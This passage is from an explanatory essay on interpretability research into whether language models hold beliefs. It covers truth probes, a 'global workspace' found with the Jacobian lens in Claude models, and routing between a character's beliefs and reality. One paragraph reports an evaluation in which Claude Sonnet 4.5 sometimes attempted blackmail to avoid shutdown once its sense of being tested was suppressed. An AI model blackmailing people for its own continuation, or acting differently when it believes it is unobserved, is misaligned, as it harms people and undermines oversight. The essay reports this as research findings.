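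Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience for researchers. A model that marked truth one way for cities and another way for numbers might still keep track of both well. Uniformity matters more for a shared store, because a part that reasons about both subjects could use the marks more easily if they had the same format.

These standards require more than representation. Yetman (2025) says in *Representation in large language models* that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information to behave robustly, and the state has a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who can only use it to mop up spills. A model's record of whether a sentence's subject is plural could also meet them, although it is probably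 not a belief. Yetman leaves open which representations, if any, are beliefs.

### Directions that separate true from false

The simplest way to find a truth tag is to run many true and false statements through a model and record its activity at one layer. Researchers then subtract the average activity for the false statements from the average for the true ones:

v = m_true − m_false.

A new statement that produces activity h gets the score v · h, where v is a direction in the space of activity, and a high score counts as "true". Marks and Tegmark used such directions and called them mass-mean probes.

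A direction that separates true sentences from false ones could still fail on negations. For example, one direction might record whether the city and country in a sentence match, while another records whether the sentence contains "not". On sentences without "not", the first direction would separate true from false perfectly. But it would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true, because Paris and France match. Only a state that combines both pieces of information would track the truth of both kinds of sentence.

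Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could change when the statements were negated. One explanation they considered was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement but have no single feature for truth. They also found that probes worked better at later layers when sentences had a more complex logical structure. This may be because a model has to evaluate A and B separately before it can evaluate "A and B". A search of one layer could therefore miss a truth tag that the model applies to all these statements, but at different layers.

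Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses such a direction by altering its activity to make a true statement look false, or the reverse, and asking it whether the statement was true. If the alteration changes the model's answer, that is evidence that it uses the direction to judge statements, but a belief should also guide decisions. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shifted its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, a model that used this representation as a belief might recommend the newspaper. In 2024, they wrote that no comprehensive tests of this kind existed.

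These experiments on truth directions date from 2023 or earlier. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues' probes did carry over to new topics, but they classified claims as true even when the model had only been given them in its prompt. The probes may have been detecting something closer to "true according to this text" than to "true".

Even with a reliable truth direction, researchers would learn only about the sentences they thought to test. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious "thought logging" system. It would take in the facts about a model's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and list the model's beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time. Ideally it would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible. The system would have to find the propositions itself and distinguish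 between attitudes, since a coding agent might believe that the tests have passed, want them to pass or merely be considering what would follow if they did. Chalmers notes that even for identifying people's attitudes, we have only piecemeal methods, which rely mostly on behaviour.

### Looking for a global workspace

The most detailed evidence of widely shared information in a language model comes from an attempt to test global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that goes back to Bernard Baars in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain consists largely of specialised processors that work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. This lets a person talk about the information and reason with it. Like Fodor's central systems, the workspace brings together information from specialised systems.

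Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version of global workspace theory they helped develop. The workspace holds very little at once, and information either enters it fully or not at all. A faint image may cause brief activity that fades without the person noticing the image, or it may trigger a sudden, sustained response across the brain, which they call ignition. Whether a machine with a workspace would be conscious is a separate question from whether it would have belief-like states.

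Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace in models made by Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with representations that a model could put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activity at one token would alter the final layer's activity at that token and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

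J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activity in layer ℓ at token t. Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that converts the final layer's activity into scores for tokens gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction in layer ℓ. More activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. It may never say the word in the text it is currently processing, and averaging over many texts is meant to separate this general readiness from the effects of any one text.

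This method is called the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the activity that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity. It seems to work like a workspace only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network's layers.

### One change that redirects many answers

When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the spider direction is active, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activity along the spider and ant directions, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a test with 50 prompts that required an unstated step like this, the swap produced the answer that was correct for the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time.

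To test for broadcast, they made the same swap and asked different questions about the same thing. After they replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for France's. If each question had drawn on a separate record of the country, altering one record would not have changed all three answers.

The exchange worked less well in the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question about each. It produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, as numbers were. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that the lens doesn't find.

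Another experiment shows that the J-space matters more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues measured the activity associated with an unstated concept and divided it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it for the same part of another concept's activity changed the model's answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent when they swapped the rest. The 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when they also kept the rest from altering the concept's J-space activity in later layers.

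The model's weights also seem suited to spreading this information. In the middle layers, MLP layers amplify J-space directions roughly ten times as much as random ones, and certain attention heads copy them from one token to another. When the researchers disabled the 1 per cent of middle-layer heads that copied these directions best, the rate at which the model reported a concept planted in its activity fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Its top prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions in ordinary text. Disabling random heads did not make it worse at reporting the concept. The copying heads are therefore specialised but not domain specific, since they pass on concepts of many kinds.

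### What the model does without it

Another experiment shows that there are limits to what the J-space controls. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage followed by a question or an instruction, and replaced Spanish with French in the J-space.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
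| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. The model evidently represents the text's language, Spanish, in at least two ways, and only one of them affects its answers about authors and currency.

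The other form resembles what Stich called a subdoxastic state, which he thought could not be reported or used in many kinds of inference. Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-space because the model could report its contents, and then found that the model also used them in many kinds of inference. Their method did not guarantee that these two features would occur together. Whatever keeps the model writing in Spanish guides its behaviour without supporting the same range of inferences. When a concept's activity was divided into parts inside and outside the J-space, the outside part affected the answer almost entirely by changing the J-space, much as a subdoxastic state can help to cause a belief without being one.

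Information can also enter the J-space when a task requires it. To continue a text with lines of about equal width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has used. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing such a text, the J-space contained no numbers. When the model was asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-space. Swapping the forties for the sixties there changed the answer to "65". The question may have caused the model to form a new belief, just as Stich thought the men in Hess's experiment would have formed one if asked about the enlarged pupils.

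None of this shows that the processes outside the J-space are encapsulated. In the Spanish experiment, the researchers changed the activity only at the question's tokens, so the model could still have taken the language directly from the passage. When the model was breaking lines, the J-space contained no numbers to swap. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of encapsulated modules outside the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache nevertheless write, in a commentary Anthropic invited, that a distinction between encapsulated modules and a workspace emerges during training. The experiments support the claim about a workspace much better than the claim about modules.

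We also can't assume that everything outside the J-space is subdoxastic. The basic lens finds only concepts named by a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. The lens might miss a belief about something without a single-token name, even if the model could use that belief in any inference.

### Active thoughts and lasting beliefs

The J-space is too small to store everything a model believes. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any point, with one or two in a single layer. It could contain only what philosophers call occurrent beliefs, which are active at a particular moment. A model's standing, or lasting, beliefs, if it has any, would have to be mainly in its weights, so the J-space is better understood as a shared channel than as a shared store.

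It is less clear how much a model needs this channel to recall what it knows. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token and tested the model on fourteen tasks. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but did not affect accuracy on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. But on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, the damaged model did worse than the smaller, undamaged Haiku 4.5. The J-space may therefore help a model retrieve or express a fact that is stored elsewhere.

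The J-space also contains things that the model does not believe. Sonnet 4.5 had "orange" in its J-space when it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. This is more like imagining an orange than believing something about one. The lens also produces only a list of words. If the list includes "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can guess how they are connected, but the lens does not show it. Nor does it show the model's attitude to the contents it finds. A truth direction does indicate something like an attitude, but to a sentence that the researcher supplies. Chalmers's thought logging would need to identify both the contents and the model's attitude to them.

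Some of the words, however, look like judgments. While Claude Opus 4.5 was reading search results that a tester had fabricated, its J-space contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection". Similar words appeared when Sonnet 4.5 faced a fictional situation in which it could blackmail an executive to try to prevent its own shutdown, which it never attempted in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

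This is stronger evidence that the model uses a representation than a changed answer to a true-or-false question would be. Something in the model seems to have represented the situation as unreal, and it affected both what the model said about it and what the model did. But removing 28 directions may have changed more than one belief, and the model still refused to blackmail anyone in most runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong.

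### What a character believes

A language model also has to represent beliefs that it need not share, such as the mistaken beliefs of a character in a story it reads or writes. If researchers find a state that represents "the cup is blue", that state may therefore represent what somebody in the text thinks rather than what the model believes.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a character's beliefs separate from reality. Their prompts said, for example, that Anna believes the cup is blue and that in reality it is red. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". They searched for small subspaces that controlled these answers. They trained each subspace so that copying its contents from one prompt to another would change the second prompt's answer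 to match, then tested it on new prompts.

One subspace, called a value slot, carries the colour. A subspace trained to control the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about reality, with 87 to 95 per cent of its original effect in the three main models. So the value slot does not determine whether the model treats a colour as Anna's belief or as reality.

A different subspace at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router, makes that selection. They copied its contents from a prompt about someone's belief about another object, of a different colour, into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's true colour. The model then gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never the colour from the other prompt. The copied activity had therefore changed whose view the model reported without supplying a colour. A second router selects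 reality, and neither router can do much of what the other does.

The models also use these routers when nothing is copied between prompts. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about the character's belief from 96 per cent to zero. Removing the reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100 to 2 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

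A model sometimes has to infer what a character believes. Suppose Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Prakash and colleagues had already described how models infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. When asked, the model uses a "lookback" to retrieve the action that Carol saw. Steele and colleagues found that changing which painter the observer saw changed the answer in 99 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, and that inferred beliefs end up in much the same value slot as stated ones. In the base models, a subspace trained on one kind of belief kept 74 to 97 per cent of its original effect when applied to the other.

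Probe results could easily mislead a search for truth tags. In one Qwen model, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. But the value slot did not carry this distinction, and the activity that selected between the two occurred at the end of the question.

Neither router necessarily shows what the model itself believes. "In reality the cup is red" is part of the story, so a model that answers "red" may just be reporting the story correctly. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found are beliefs. Their detailed experiments used only models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and short, artificial sentences, mostly about colours.

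A story that contradicts something the model knows would be more informative. The prompt could say that Anna believes Paris is in France but that in reality it is in Italy. Researchers would ask the model where Paris is in the story, and then which country's railway a real traveller should use to get there. If the reality router controlled only the first answer, it would concern what is true in the story, and researchers would have to look elsewhere for the model's own belief.

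### Belief states as probabilities

In mathematics, a "belief state" is a probability distribution over the hidden causes of what an observer sees. Suppose a machine contains one of two mechanisms. The first prints the letter A 90 per cent of the time and the second prints it 30 per cent of the time. An observer who starts with no idea which mechanism is inside gives each a probability of 0.5. After one A, the probability of the first mechanism is

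(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75,

and after a second A it is 0.9. The probability that the next letter will also be A is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The belief state contains everything the observer needs from the earlier letters to predict the next one.

Computing something similar would help a network predict text. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from sources with known hidden states, and found that a linear map could recover belief states, which are probability distributions over those hidden states, from the residual stream. These are beliefs only in a technical sense. Probabilities in a distribution are coherent by definition, but a network might use them only to predict the next symbol. They would then lack the broad influence on inference and action that we expect of beliefs.

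A network might keep information about separate causes in separate subspaces because doing so requires fewer numbers. Ten independent yes-or-no causes have 1,024 possible combinations, so a distribution over all of them takes 1,023 numbers, while storing a separate probability for each cause takes only ten. Researchers can test for this by training a small transformer on data from a source with several known causes. If the transformer stores the causes separately, each new cause should add dimensions rather than multiply them, and altering one subspace should change the probabilities for only one cause.

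Separate storage loses no information as long as the causes remain independent given what the network has read. But suppose the network reads that exactly one of two suspects is guilty, and each is guilty with a probability of 0.5. Two separate records would imply a probability of 0.25 that both are guilty, so the network would also need to store the connection between the suspects' guilt. Fragmentation similarly loses information when the beliefs in different stores are related.

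A model that kept such probabilities in its workspace should remain undecided when the evidence is evenly balanced. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activity reflected the proportions of the blend. From about the point where the workspace begins, the activity settled sharply on one country or the other, especially in the J-space. But no ordinary text contains a word halfway between two countries' names, so the model may treat this kind of ambiguity differently from uncertainty about which suspect is guilty.
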